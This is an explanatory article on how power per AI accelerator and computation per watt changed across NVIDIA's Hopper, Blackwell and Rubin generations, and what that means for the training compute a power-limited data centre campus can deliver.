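# Power per AI accelerator and computation per watt, from Nvidia's Hopper to Rubin

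## Watts, operations and the path from grid connection to training run

An AI accelerator is a chip package that does the arithmetic for training and running neural networks. Most of this arithmetic is multiplying and adding numbers in large matrices, and an accelerator does many of these operations at once. NVIDIA, which makes the best-known accelerators, introduced its H100 in 2022 with a rated power of up to 700 watts. Its Rubin accelerator of 2026 is rated at 1,800 to 2,300 watts. Arithmetic per watt also rose over those four years, but the size of the gain depends on the number of bits in each number, how busy a training run keeps the hardware, and how much electricity everything around the chips uses. These factors determine how much training a company can do on a campus with a fixed electricity supply.

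### Counting the arithmetic

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Calculating 1.5 × 2.25 + 4 takes two FLOPs. Training a recent frontier language model takes around 10²⁶, according to the research group Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, this would take about 400 million years.

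FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures speed. They are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPS" for both. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s, or 1,000 teraFLOP/s) would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers spread a training run over a very large number of accelerators.

Accelerator counts can also be ambiguous. A Blackwell GPU (graphics processing unit, the older name that NVIDIA still uses for its accelerators) counts as one accelerator, although it contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, connected by a fast link to work as a single processor. NVIDIA also sells the GB200, a "superchip" that holds two of these GPUs and an ordinary processor. A headline about 50,000 GB200 chips could therefore mean 50,000 accelerators or 100,000. The notes to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates data centre capacity,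 suggest that industry sources usually mean the smaller number.

A number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number and what those bits represent. BF16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses 4, plus scale factors shared by groups of numbers. Using fewer bits reduces precision. One version of FP8 has a sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits, so it can represent only eight values from 1 up to but not including 2, and it rounds 1.1 to 1.125. BF16, with seven fraction bits, rounds 1.1 to about 1.102. In exchange for the lower precision, FP8 on the H100 halves the storage each number needs and doubles the throughput of the 16-bit formats (NVIDIA, 2022).

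Manufacturers quote a chip's peak speed as either a dense rate, which counts every multiplication, or a sparse rate, which assumes that some of the values are zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 3,958 teraFLOP/s in FP8, which is the sparse rate and twice the dense rate of 1,979. Epoch AI routinely halves sparse figures because it believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

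Halving the sparse rate does not give the dense rate for every chip, however. For a rack of Blackwell Ultra accelerators, NVIDIA lists 1.4 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP) in 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity and 1.1 without. For Rubin, it lists 50 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4 as a sparse rate for inference (running a finished model) and 35 as a dense rate for training. Comparing a sparse rate with a dense one can also hide progress. Rubin's dense BF16 rate of 4,000 teraFLOP/s is about twice the H100's sparse rate of 1,979 but about four times its dense rate.

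No training run reaches a chip's peak FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run turns into useful model arithmetic. An H100 has a dense BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, so if it performs 396 teraFLOP/s of useful model arithmetic, its utilisation is 40%. For much of the remaining time, its arithmetic units are idle until data arrives from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) cites a range of 20% to 70% for training, depending on the size of the model and how the developer divides it among the chips. That estimate dates from 2022, so it suggests a plausible range for current hardware but is not a measurement of it.

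Epoch AI also measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the H100's peak dense 8-bit performance. One Rubin GPU, at 17.5 petaFLOP/s in FP8, counts as 8.8 H100s. A comparison in BF16 would give about four. The unit makes it easy to add up different chips, but it doesn't account for power use.

### Counting the electricity

A watt is one joule of energy per second. An accelerator's rated power, which data sheets list as thermal design power or TDP, is the maximum sustained power that engineers design its electrical supply and cooling to handle. An H100 running at its rated 700 watts for an hour uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours. Actual draw can fall below the rating or briefly exceed it, and operators can set a lower power limit on the H100.

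Dividing speed by power gives the usual measure of efficiency, FLOP/s per watt. Since a watt is a joule per second, the seconds cancel:

(FLOP ÷ second) ÷ (joule ÷ second) = FLOP ÷ joule

FLOP/s per watt and FLOP per joule are the same quantity, and "FLOP per watt" is a common shorthand for both. For the H100 in dense FP8, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s divided by 700 watts is about 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little under 10 gigawatt-hours. Any real run would use more, because this figure assumes that every chip works at its peak throughout and that nothing else on the site uses electricity. At 40% utilisation and full rated power, the chips alone would need about 25 gigawatt-hours.

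Electricity from the grid, on-site generators or both reaches the campus through a substation. Epoch AI divides its use into nested groups. The smallest group contains only the accelerators. The next covers the whole servers, adding ordinary processors, storage and internal connections. The third adds the rest of the IT equipment, mainly the switches between servers and the machines that manage them, and its total is called IT power. The last group is the whole facility, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates that less than half of the facility's power at full load goes to the accelerators.

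The standard measure of the outermost layer is power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The Green Grid, an industry consortium, developed it, and IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness* dates its introduction to 2006. PUE is a data centre's total energy consumption divided by that of its IT equipment over the same period, as defined in ISO/IEC (2016), the first edition of the international standard. A site that uses 1.2 gigawatt-hours in a day, including 1.0 for IT equipment, has a PUE of 1.2 for that day. The current edition, ISO/IEC (2026), revises the measurement rules.

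A grid connection has to carry a facility's highest load, so Epoch AI sizes it with peak PUE, the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity, rather than the annual average. It expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than the average because hot days require more cooling. With a peak PUE of 1.2, a 120-megawatt connection supports 100 megawatts of IT equipment. Neither peak nor average PUE shows how much of the IT power reaches the accelerators, so a site with an excellent PUE can still use a good deal of power on switches and CPUs.

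Site power per accelerator avoids this problem by dividing the total power of the facility by the number of accelerators it supports. NVIDIA's planning figure for a 100-megawatt site built to its own design is 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts each. This is tight because it leaves only 200 to 700 watts per GPU, beyond the rated power, for everything else at the site.

### From Hopper to Rubin

The Hopper generation began in 2022 with the H100, which added support for FP8. In November 2023 NVIDIA (2023) announced the H200, which has the same architecture but larger and faster memory. In March 2024 NVIDIA (2024) launched Blackwell, which includes the B200 GPU and the GB200, a superchip that joins two B200s to a Grace processor. The NVL72 rack holds 36 of these superchips, and its 72 GPUs communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's own chip-to-chip connection.

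Blackwell Ultra, which includes the B300 and GB300, is an upgraded Blackwell that NVIDIA designed for reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer. Supermicro (2025), a server maker, announced systems for it on 18 March 2025, and The Decoder (2025) reported that it marked NVIDIA's move to a planned annual cycle. When NVIDIA (2026) launched Rubin on 5 January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of an "annual cadence" of new generations. The company promised Rubin products in the second half of the year and now lists the Vera Rubin NVL72 as available.

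### From site power to a finished run

These quantities fit together in one identity:

training FLOP = (site power ÷ site power per accelerator) × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time

The division gives the number of accelerators the site can run. Multiplying that number by each accelerator's peak speed gives the campus's theoretical speed, and multiplying again by utilisation and time gives the completed work. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of real data centres in the same way, going from facility power to IT power, then to the number of chips, then to FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, on its older database of computing clusters, does the reverse, multiplying the number of chips by their rated power and by overhead factors to find the power a cluster needs.

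Different things move each term:

- Site power depends on the grid connection and on any generators the operator installs.
- Site power per accelerator rises with the chip's rated power and with the overhead of servers, networks and cooling.
- Peak FLOP/s depends on the design of the chip and on the number format, and it means the dense rate.
- Utilisation depends on the model, the software, and the speed of memory and networks.
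- Time is however long the developer will let a run go on.

NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, each with a peak of 17.5 petaFLOP/s in dense FP8, so the site's peak is 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A run at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would complete about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly twenty times Ostrovsky's figure for a recent frontier model. Training entirely in BF16 at the same utilisation would reduce the total to 5 × 10²⁶ with the same hardware and electricity supply. If each GPU needed 4 kilowatts of site power instead of 2.5, the site would hold 25,000 of them and the FP8 total would fall to about 1.4 × 10²⁷.

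The same sum works in units of energy. Site power multiplied by time is the energy that the campus uses, and peak FLOP/s divided by site power per accelerator is FLOP per joule, this time for the whole site:

training FLOP = site energy × site FLOP per joule × utilisation

In the Rubin example, 216 gigawatt-hours at 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule and 40% utilisation again give 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The identity shows that a campus that cannot get more electricity can do more computation only if FLOP per joule or utilisation rises, or if the run lasts longer. A new chip that draws three times the power and does three times the arithmetic does not increase the campus's total computation if the overheads grow in proportion.

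### Why power can be the limit

All of this assumes that the operator has enough accelerators to fill the site. If chips or the money to buy them are scarce, some of the power goes unused and the number of chips sets the limit. Of the two, money seems the more likely constraint. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. Ostrovsky concludes that companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too, and expects American electricity supply to keep up with demand.

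That argument is about price and national supply over several years, but a particular campus needs a large amount of power in one place by a certain date. Ostrovsky also reports that grid connection points have been a bottleneck, and that companies have avoided this by generating power on site, typically from natural gas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a plan for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid later for more power. It also notes that American developers favour states such as Texas because their gas and lighter regulation make it easier to bring gigawatts to a single site.

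Building at this scale is slow by the standards of the chip industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power, some of it projected. The upper end is nearly as long as the time between the launches of Hopper and Rubin. An operator that settles its power supply at the start may have several generations of accelerator to choose from before the site reaches full capacity, and more afterwards. Servers cost so much that replacing the accelerators every year would be prohibitively expensive, but the operator could get more computation from the same connection with each new building or refit.

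Developers can sometimes get around this limit. Ostrovsky notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis. The site's capacity was also only about a seventh of a gigawatt. Epoch AI describes another way to get power sooner, in which a data centre agrees to cut its load during peak demand, for perhaps 1% to 5% of the year, in return for a supply it could not otherwise have had. In the identity, this slightly reduces running time and increases site power.

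## Why each accelerator draws more power

Roughly half of the rise in rated power from the H100 to Rubin comes from the second large die that NVIDIA added to each package, starting with Blackwell. The rest comes from higher power per die, which includes power for faster memory and faster links to other chips. Smaller transistors used to offset such growth, but they no longer offset all of it.

### Rated power by generation

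The H200 has the same 700-watt rating as the H100. For Blackwell, the figure depends on the server. NVIDIA engineers tested 1,000-watt B200s in eight-GPU servers (Narayanaswamy, Patel, Karlin et al., *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles*, 2025). In a GB200 superchip, each B200 can draw up to 1,200 watts, according to Sun's personal web page comparing the generations. The page lists 2,700 watts for the whole superchip, so its two B200s would leave 300 watts for the Grace processor. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) gives 1,400 watts for the B300, but Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions* lists 1,100 watts for the same GPU in an air-cooled server.

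Sources give two power figures for Rubin, 1,800 and 2,300 watts per GPU. In its Vera Rubin datasheet of June 2026, NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts in its performance projections for the NVL4, a four-GPU system for scientific computing. The 2,300-watt figure comes from analysts and the trade press. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* described it as an increase from an original 1,800 watts and traced it to an unofficial source. In *Vera Rubin*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) say that the two figures are default power settings of the same chip.

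Other evidence supports the higher number. *Powering the Next Generation of AI in Every Data Center*, a product page from the server maker 2CRSi, lists Rubin GPUs at 2,300 watts each. NVIDIA's overview of power management gives no wattage per GPU, but it uses a rack rating of 227 kilowatts at the higher setting. The rack has 36 boards with two GPUs and a CPU each, and Chu and colleagues put each board at about 4,800 watts. The boards would take about 173 kilowatts, leaving a plausible 54 kilowatts for switches, network cards and losses. The 2,300-watt setting is probably real, although the number appears in neither NVIDIA document.

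| Accelerator | Compute dies | Rated power | Watts per die | Source of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 1 | 700 W | 700 | NVIDIA |
| B200, eight-GPU server | 2 | 1,000 W | 500 | Narayanaswamy and colleagues |
| B200 in GB200 | 2 | 1,200 W | 600 | Sun |
| B300, air-cooled | 2 | 1,100 W | 550 | Supermicro |
| B300, highest rating | 2 | 1,400 W | 700 | Tchakoute and Tadonki |
| Rubin, lower setting | 2 | 1,800 W | 900 | NVIDIA |
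| Rubin, higher setting | 2 | 2,300 W | 1,150 | Chu and colleagues; 2CRSi |

Watts per die is the package's rated power divided by its number of compute dies, so it includes a share of the power drawn by the memory and everything else in the package.

### Switching power and leakage

A digital chip spends most of its power charging and discharging very small capacitances, which are the gates of its transistors and the wires between them. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V takes C × V² of energy from the supply. Half of that turns into heat straight away, and the other half turns into heat when the circuit discharges. Adding this up over the whole chip and over every tick of its clock gives:

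switching power ≈ activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the fraction of the chip's capacitance that charges on an average tick. It is high during large matrix multiplications and low when the arithmetic units are waiting for data, which is one reason actual power draw varies so much around a fixed rating. Capacitance grows with the number of transistors and the length of the wiring.

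Transistors also leak some current when they are off, whether or not the chip is doing useful work. This leakage roughly doubles for every 10°C rise in temperature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C*.

In practice, the voltage and frequency terms in the formula tend to rise together. Every signal has to settle before the next clock tick. A higher voltage pushes more current through each transistor, so signals settle sooner and the clock can run faster. Near a chip's top clock speed, each further step in speed needs a larger step in voltage.

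If an operator raises voltage and frequency by 10% each, switching power rises by 33% (1.1² × 1.1 = 1.331). The chip does at most 10% more arithmetic, so FLOP per joule falls by at least 17%. Leakage power also rises. In a 1,000-watt chip with 800 watts of switching power and 200 of leakage, a split chosen only for illustration, switching power rises to about 1,065 watts and leakage to at least 220, for a total of at least 1,285. If the extra power also makes the chip 10°C hotter, leakage doubles to about 440 watts and the total reaches about 1,505.

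The same rule applies when voltage and frequency are reduced, and measurements on the H100 roughly agree with it. Cutting both by 10% should save about 27% of switching power. Narayanaswamy and colleagues applied efficiency settings to H100s that reduced power by 18% to 36%, depending on the application, and speed by 3% to 16%. Those settings also reduce power in parts of the chip that the application barely uses, so not all of the savings come from the lower clock speed.

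The same team got a very different result on the B200, where lowering the clock alone reduced performance by 10% and data centre power by only 5%. They explain that a 1,000-watt B200 already runs at an efficient point on its voltage-frequency curve, and that the rest of the system still draws the same power. Once a chip is near its minimum voltage, slowing the clock reduces switching power only in proportion to the clock speed and does not reduce leakage. The cubic rule is therefore a fair guide for the top few per cent of clock speed but a poor one at lower speeds. The B200 result also suggests why NVIDIA could raise Blackwell's power to 1,200 and then 1,400 watts without a new generation of silicon.

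### The end of Dennard scaling

For about three decades, chipmakers could add transistors and raise clock speeds without making a given area of silicon any hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out the reason in 1974. Shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30% and lower its voltage by 30% too. Each term in the formula then changes:

- Capacitance per transistor falls to 0.7 of its former value.
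- Voltage squared falls to 0.49.
- Frequency can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

The product is 0.49, so each transistor uses about half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same.

This depended on lowering the voltage each time, and leakage eventually prevented that. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Lowering the supply voltage without losing speed means lowering the threshold too, but a transistor with a lower threshold leaks more current when it is off. At room temperature, each tenfold cut in leakage requires raising the threshold by at least 60 millivolts. This limit comes from the electrons' thermal energy, so better manufacturing of conventional transistors can't remove it. By the mid-2000s, designers had largely stopped lowering thresholds, and supply voltages levelled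 off at around one volt.

GPU supply voltages are still about 1 volt. Chu and colleagues describe how the board in a Rubin server steps its supply down from 50 volts to 12, and then to that level, before it reaches the GPU. At about 1 volt, delivering 2,300 watts to a single package takes about 2,300 amperes.

If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors by 30% cuts the power each one uses by only 30% at the same clock speed. Twice as many fit in the same area, so power per square millimetre rises by 40%. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors and draws 700 watts, or 8.8 nanowatts per transistor. Rubin has 336 billion, which use 5.4 nanowatts each on the lower power setting and 6.8 on the higher. Power per transistor fell by between 22% and 39%, but the number of transistors grew by a factor of 4.2, so total power rose. Tchakoute and Tadonki conclude that power delivery and heat removal,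 rather than transistor density, now limit performance, and they connect the end of Dennard scaling with the rise of specialised chips.

### More silicon and more power in each die

An H100 die is close to the largest area that a chipmaking tool can print in one exposure, so NVIDIA had to add a second die to put much more silicon in a package. Two dies at the H100's power would have drawn 1,400 watts, but the B200 launched with a 1,000-watt version, at 500 watts per die. The number of compute dies has stayed at two since then, so the rise from 1,000 to 2,300 watts comes entirely from higher power per die. Because the dies have stayed about the same size, the heat given off per square millimetre has risen by a similar proportion.

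At its lower power setting, Rubin draws 1,100 watts more than the H100. Adding a second 700-watt die accounts for 700 of those watts, and higher power per die accounts for the other 400. At the higher setting, the difference is 1,600 watts, with 700 from the second die and 900 from higher power per die.

According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain the arithmetic units, compared with 160 in Blackwell. NVIDIA also doubled the width of the matrix units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers and raised the clock speed from 1.90 to 2.38 gigahertz. More and wider units mean more capacitance to charge each clock cycle, though a newer manufacturing process offsets part of this. The 25% increase in clock speed would by itself raise a 1,200-watt Blackwell to 1,500 watts if the voltage stayed the same and all of its power went to switching.

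Memory also accounts for part of the rise. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips next to the compute dies, inside the same package. The H100's memory moves 3.35 terabytes per second, and Rubin's moves up to 22. At full bandwidth, each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) needed to move a bit adds 27 watts to an H100's power and 176 watts to a Rubin's. Assuming, for illustration, that both use 3 picojoules per bit, memory traffic would draw about 80 watts on the H100 and 530 on Rubin. The 450-watt difference would be more than a quarter of the rise to 2,300 watts.

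Links to other GPUs contribute less to the increase. NVLink's bandwidth rose from 0.9 to 3.6 terabytes per second, which raises its power from about 7 to 29 watts for every picojoule it uses per bit. NVIDIA's specifications don't divide the rated power between arithmetic, memory and links, and a training run seldom uses all three at their maximum at once. The rise in watts per compute die therefore probably overstates the increase in power used for arithmetic.

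### Two power settings for one chip

NVIDIA calls Rubin's highest GPU power setting Max-P. It calls the lower setting Max-Q and defines it as the one with the best application performance per watt. Software sets the limit, and Chu and colleagues report that operators can choose any other value up to 2,300 watts. NVIDIA's *Power and Thermals* also describes Max-P and Max-Q profiles for the earlier GB200.

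Max-P gives a GPU 28% more power than Max-Q. If the cubic rule held over that range, the GPU would run about 8.5% faster. Chu and colleagues give no exact gain, but they say Max-P adds 20% to the power of a whole rack and raises performance by much less. The 8.5% may even be too high, because Max-Q does more than slow the clock. On the B200, Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that efficiency profiles for training saved 5% of data centre power and reduced performance by only 1%. The profiles also adjust the memory clock and the power used by the chip's internal and external links.

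For a campus with a fixed power supply, Max-Q is clearly better on these numbers. The power needed for 100 racks at Max-P would run 120 at Max-Q, and those 120 would do about 11% more computation. Several large cloud companies and AI labs already run their GPUs below maximum power for this reason, according to Chu and colleagues. Site-wide software can also move unused power from one rack to another.

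A buyer with spare power but a limited number of accelerators has the opposite incentive, because Max-P gets more work out of hardware the buyer already owns. Max-P also reduces the number of GPUs needed for a job. Tom's Hardware points out that this reduces traffic on the network between them, which can make the whole cluster more efficient.

Adding GPUs and running each GPU at higher power have surprisingly similar costs. Epoch AI's estimate of capital cost works out at $38 per watt of IT power, of which $12 is for everything other than servers and networks. A Rubin GPU at Max-Q accounts for about 2.5 kilowatts of IT power, or $95,000 of capital. To get 8.5% more computation, an operator could buy 8.5% more GPUs, at about $8,000 per existing GPU, or switch to Max-P and spend about $6,000 per GPU on another half-kilowatt of power supply and cooling. Max-P would also use about 2,500 kilowatt-hours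 more per existing GPU each year than the extra GPUs would, costing perhaps a few hundred dollars. The inputs are rough, so I would not put much weight on a $2,000 difference, but a buyer who prefers fewer, hotter chips isn't necessarily making a mistake.

NVIDIA has its own reasons to offer the higher setting. Tom's Hardware reported that the company wanted Rubin to be markedly faster than AMD's MI455X, which was expected to run at about 1,700 watts. A higher power limit may also let NVIDIA sell more of the chips it makes, because some dies reach the advertised speed only at a higher voltage, which draws more power.

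Even when operators choose Max-Q, NVIDIA advises them to size the electrical distribution and cooling near the racks for Max-P, and only the facility's main water loop for Max-Q.

### Getting the heat out

Almost all the electricity that enters a package leaves it as heat. The heat passes through a thin layer of thermal material, a metal lid known as a heat spreader, a second thermal layer, and a cold plate with liquid running through it. Together these have a thermal resistance, the number of degrees of temperature difference needed to push one watt through:

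die temperature ≈ coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

NVIDIA designed the Vera Rubin rack for coolant that arrives at 45°C, because warm coolant reduces the need for chillers. Tom's Hardware puts the temperature of the dies at 95°C or more. With a 50-degree difference between coolant and die, a 2,300-watt package can have a thermal resistance of at most about 0.02°C per watt. A 700-watt H100 could have about 0.07°C per watt across the same temperature difference. Colder coolant would allow a higher thermal resistance, but chilling it would use more electricity elsewhere on the site.

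The B300's power rating in Supermicro's air-cooled server is 300 watts below its highest rating, which suggests how much cooling matters. For Rubin, 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* lists liquid cooling as a requirement for both the eight-GPU server and the full rack.

To reach such a low resistance, NVIDIA changed almost every layer above the die. The design that Chu and colleagues describe has a two-part lid with a stiffener to keep the package flat, and liquid metal between the lid and the cold plate. Gold plating protects the surfaces from the liquid metal. The channels in the cold plate are 100 microns apart instead of 150, which gives the coolant more surface to draw heat from.

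Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors* that the two-part lid warped too much in high-volume production and that NVIDIA replaced it with a one-piece lid, which delayed the chip. The materials in a large package expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can bend the package, and even a slight bend opens gaps in the thermal layers. Mujtaba also reported that an indium-graphite thermal material was unstable and that NVIDIA was switching to ordinary graphite for both power settings. These are rumours, drawn largely from social media posts, but they fit the earlier description of a two-part lid and concern the parts of the design with the least margin. NVIDIA now lists the rack as available, so any such problems did not stop the launch.

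Better cooling also saves power directly, by reducing leakage. Frore Systems, which makes cold plates, projects that running a Rubin 10°C cooler could increase its output by about 15%. If that gain came entirely from halving the leakage, leakage would have to account for at least a quarter of the chip's original power. That is possible for a chip at 95°C, but the projection comes from Frore's own thermal model, and the company has a commercial interest in the result.

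### Rubin Ultra and Feynman

Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to Rubin, has no firm power rating. NVIDIA showed it at its 2025 conference in the new Kyber rack. Walton, in *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*, reported a target of around 600 kilowatts for 576 GPUs and noted that nobody had given clear power numbers. NVIDIA was then counting each compute die as a GPU, so the target comes to about 1,040 watts per die, including a share of the power used by the rest of the rack. At the four dies per package NVIDIA planned at the time, each package would draw about 4,200 watts on the same basis.

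Nvidia may have cancelled the four-die package. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, cited concerns about manufacturing it, and Mujtaba reported the same change. Using two dies per package would halve the figure to about 2,100 watts without changing the power of each die. A forecast for "one Rubin Ultra" therefore means little without the assumed number of dies.

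The rack is also uncertain. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributed the reported delay to circuit board problems, citing SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA replied that its roadmap was intact, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) noted that the company did not address the delay. The cooling design was still being discussed in late October. *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026) compared cold plates with 0.1-millimetre channels, about the scale of Rubin's, with vapour chambers, which are sealed vessels that spread heat by evaporating and condensing a liquid.

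Even less information is available about Feynman, the generation NVIDIA plans for 2028. Any wattage for it is a forecast, and would depend as much on the number of dies in the package as on the power each die draws.

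## Computation per watt in each number format

At its lower power setting, a Rubin GPU can draw 2.6 times as much power as an H100. It does about 4 times as much arithmetic in BF16 and nearly 9 times as much in FP8, so its computation per watt is 1.6 times as high in BF16 and 3.4 times as high in FP8. A developer who moves from BF16 on the H100 to NVFP4 on Rubin gets about 14 times as much arithmetic per joule, or about 11 times as much at the higher power setting. Most of that gain comes from using shorter numbers and from the additional hardware NVIDIA chose to build for them.

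### Dense rates and rated power

The table gives each accelerator's dense peak in petaFLOP/s, and that peak divided by rated power, in teraFLOP/s per watt. All the rates and power ratings are NVIDIA's except Rubin's 2,300 watts.

| Accelerator | Rated power | BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit | BF16 per watt | FP8 per watt | 4-bit per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 1.41 | 2.83 | none |
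| B200, eight-GPU server | 1,000 W | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| B200 in GB200 | 1,200 W | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2.08 | 4.17 | 8.33 |
| B300 in GB300 | 1,400 W | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 1.79 | 3.57 | 10.7 |
| Rubin, lower setting | 1,800 W | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 2.22 | 9.72 | 19.4 |
| Rubin, higher setting | 2,300 W | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 1.74 | 7.61 | 15.2 |

For the H100 and B200, the dense rates are half of NVIDIA's published sparse rates. In its Blackwell datasheet, NVIDIA (2026) lists a sparse FP8 rate of 9 petaFLOP/s for the B200 in an eight-GPU server and 10 petaFLOP/s for the B200 in a GB200. The B300's rates are NVIDIA's totals for the GB300 rack divided by its 72 GPUs. The rack's BF16 total of 360 petaFLOP/s is sparse, so it also needs halving, but its 4-bit total of 1,080 petaFLOP/s is already dense.

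The B200 is more efficient in the lower-power server than in a GB200, where it draws up to 20% more power but does 11% more arithmetic. The B300 is also more efficient in a lower-power server. NVIDIA lists 108 petaFLOP/s of dense 4-bit arithmetic for an eight-GPU B300 system, or 13.5 per GPU. Supermicro lists 1,100 watts per GPU for its air-cooled version, which gives 12.3 teraFLOP/s per watt, compared with 10.7 in the GB300.

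The table's figures for Rubin's efficiency at 1,800 watts may be slightly too high. NVIDIA publishes one set of peak rates for the chip, and they match its full clock speed of 2.38 gigahertz, which it may not sustain at 1,800 watts. If running at that power reduces the clock speed by about 7.8%, an estimate based on the cubic rule, the figures per watt fall to about 2.0 in BF16, 9.0 in FP8 and 17.9 in NVFP4. NVIDIA multiplies the full rates by 40,000 GPUs, without this reduction, to describe its 100-megawatt site.

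Dividing by rated power also assumes that a chip draws its maximum power in every format. A chip that draws less in BF16, because its 8-bit and 4-bit circuits are idle, would be more efficient in BF16 than the table shows. NVIDIA doesn't publish power draw by format. Rated power is still the more useful denominator for planning a site, because the operator has to supply it whichever format the developer chooses.

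### How mixed rates distort the comparison

Secondary sources often put dense and sparse rates side by side. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists a dense BF16 rate of 2.25 petaFLOP/s for the B200 and a sparse rate of 5 petaFLOP/s for the B300, with power ratings of 1,200 and 1,400 watts. BF16 computation per watt fell by 14% from the B200 in a GB200 to the B300, because the two have the same dense rate and the B300 has a higher power rating. Dividing the table's rates by its power ratings would incorrectly give a 90% rise.

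The claim that Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell also compares a sparse rate with a dense one. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports improvements of 5 times for inference and 3.5 times for training. The inference figure is Rubin's sparse rate of 50 petaFLOP/s divided by Blackwell's dense rate of 10 petaFLOP/s. Rubin is 2.5 times as fast when both rates are sparse and 3.5 times as fast when both are dense.

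Sparse rates are a poor guide to useful work. In the pattern that NVIDIA supports, the chip keeps two values in every group of four and treats the other two as zero. NVIDIA introduced this for a model's weights with Ampere, the generation before Hopper. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) say in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that nobody used it, because it required pruning and retraining the model. Rubin can also apply the pattern, without retraining, to activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it runs. But NVIDIA has published no data on how much this reduces accuracy, and Ibarra and colleagues doubt that a model can lose half of its attention scores without becoming less accurate.

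### Why fewer bits take less energy

The reciprocal of each figure in the table is the energy per operation. At peak throughput and rated power, an H100 uses 0.71 picojoules per BF16 operation and 0.35 per FP8 operation. Rubin at 1,800 watts uses 0.45 picojoules in BF16, 0.10 in FP8 and 0.05 in NVFP4. These figures include the energy used by everything in the package, so the arithmetic circuits themselves use less.

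A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a significand, which holds its digits. To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the significands. Much as in long multiplication, it multiplies every bit of one significand by every bit of the other and adds up the results. Multiplying two significands of *n* bits therefore takes *n*² one-bit products.

The significand, including a leading 1 that the format doesn't normally store, is 8 bits long in BF16, 4 in the version of FP8 with three fraction bits, and 2 in NVFP4, whose 4-bit values have one fraction bit. Multiplying two significands therefore takes 64 one-bit products in BF16, 16 in that version of FP8, and 4 in NVFP4. For example, multiplying 1.5 by 1.5 in NVFP4 means multiplying binary 1.1 by 1.1, which takes four one-bit products and gives binary 10.01, or 2.25.

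Older estimates for whole circuits fit this rule well. In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated that multiplying two integers on a 45-nanometre chip took 0.2 picojoules for 8-bit numbers and 3.1 picojoules for 32-bit numbers, so four times as many bits took about 16 times as much energy. The energy used by addition grows more nearly in proportion to the number of bits, and he estimated it at 0.03 picojoules for 8-bit numbers and 0.1 picojoules for 32-bit numbers.

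A chip doesn't get the full benefit of the square rule, because it does more than multiply. The circuit also has to add each product to a running total, which it keeps in a longer format, usually 32 bits, so that small errors don't build up. That format doesn't get shorter when the inputs do. With NVFP4, the circuit also has to apply scale factors. According to NVIDIA, each group of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale, and each array has a 32-bit one.

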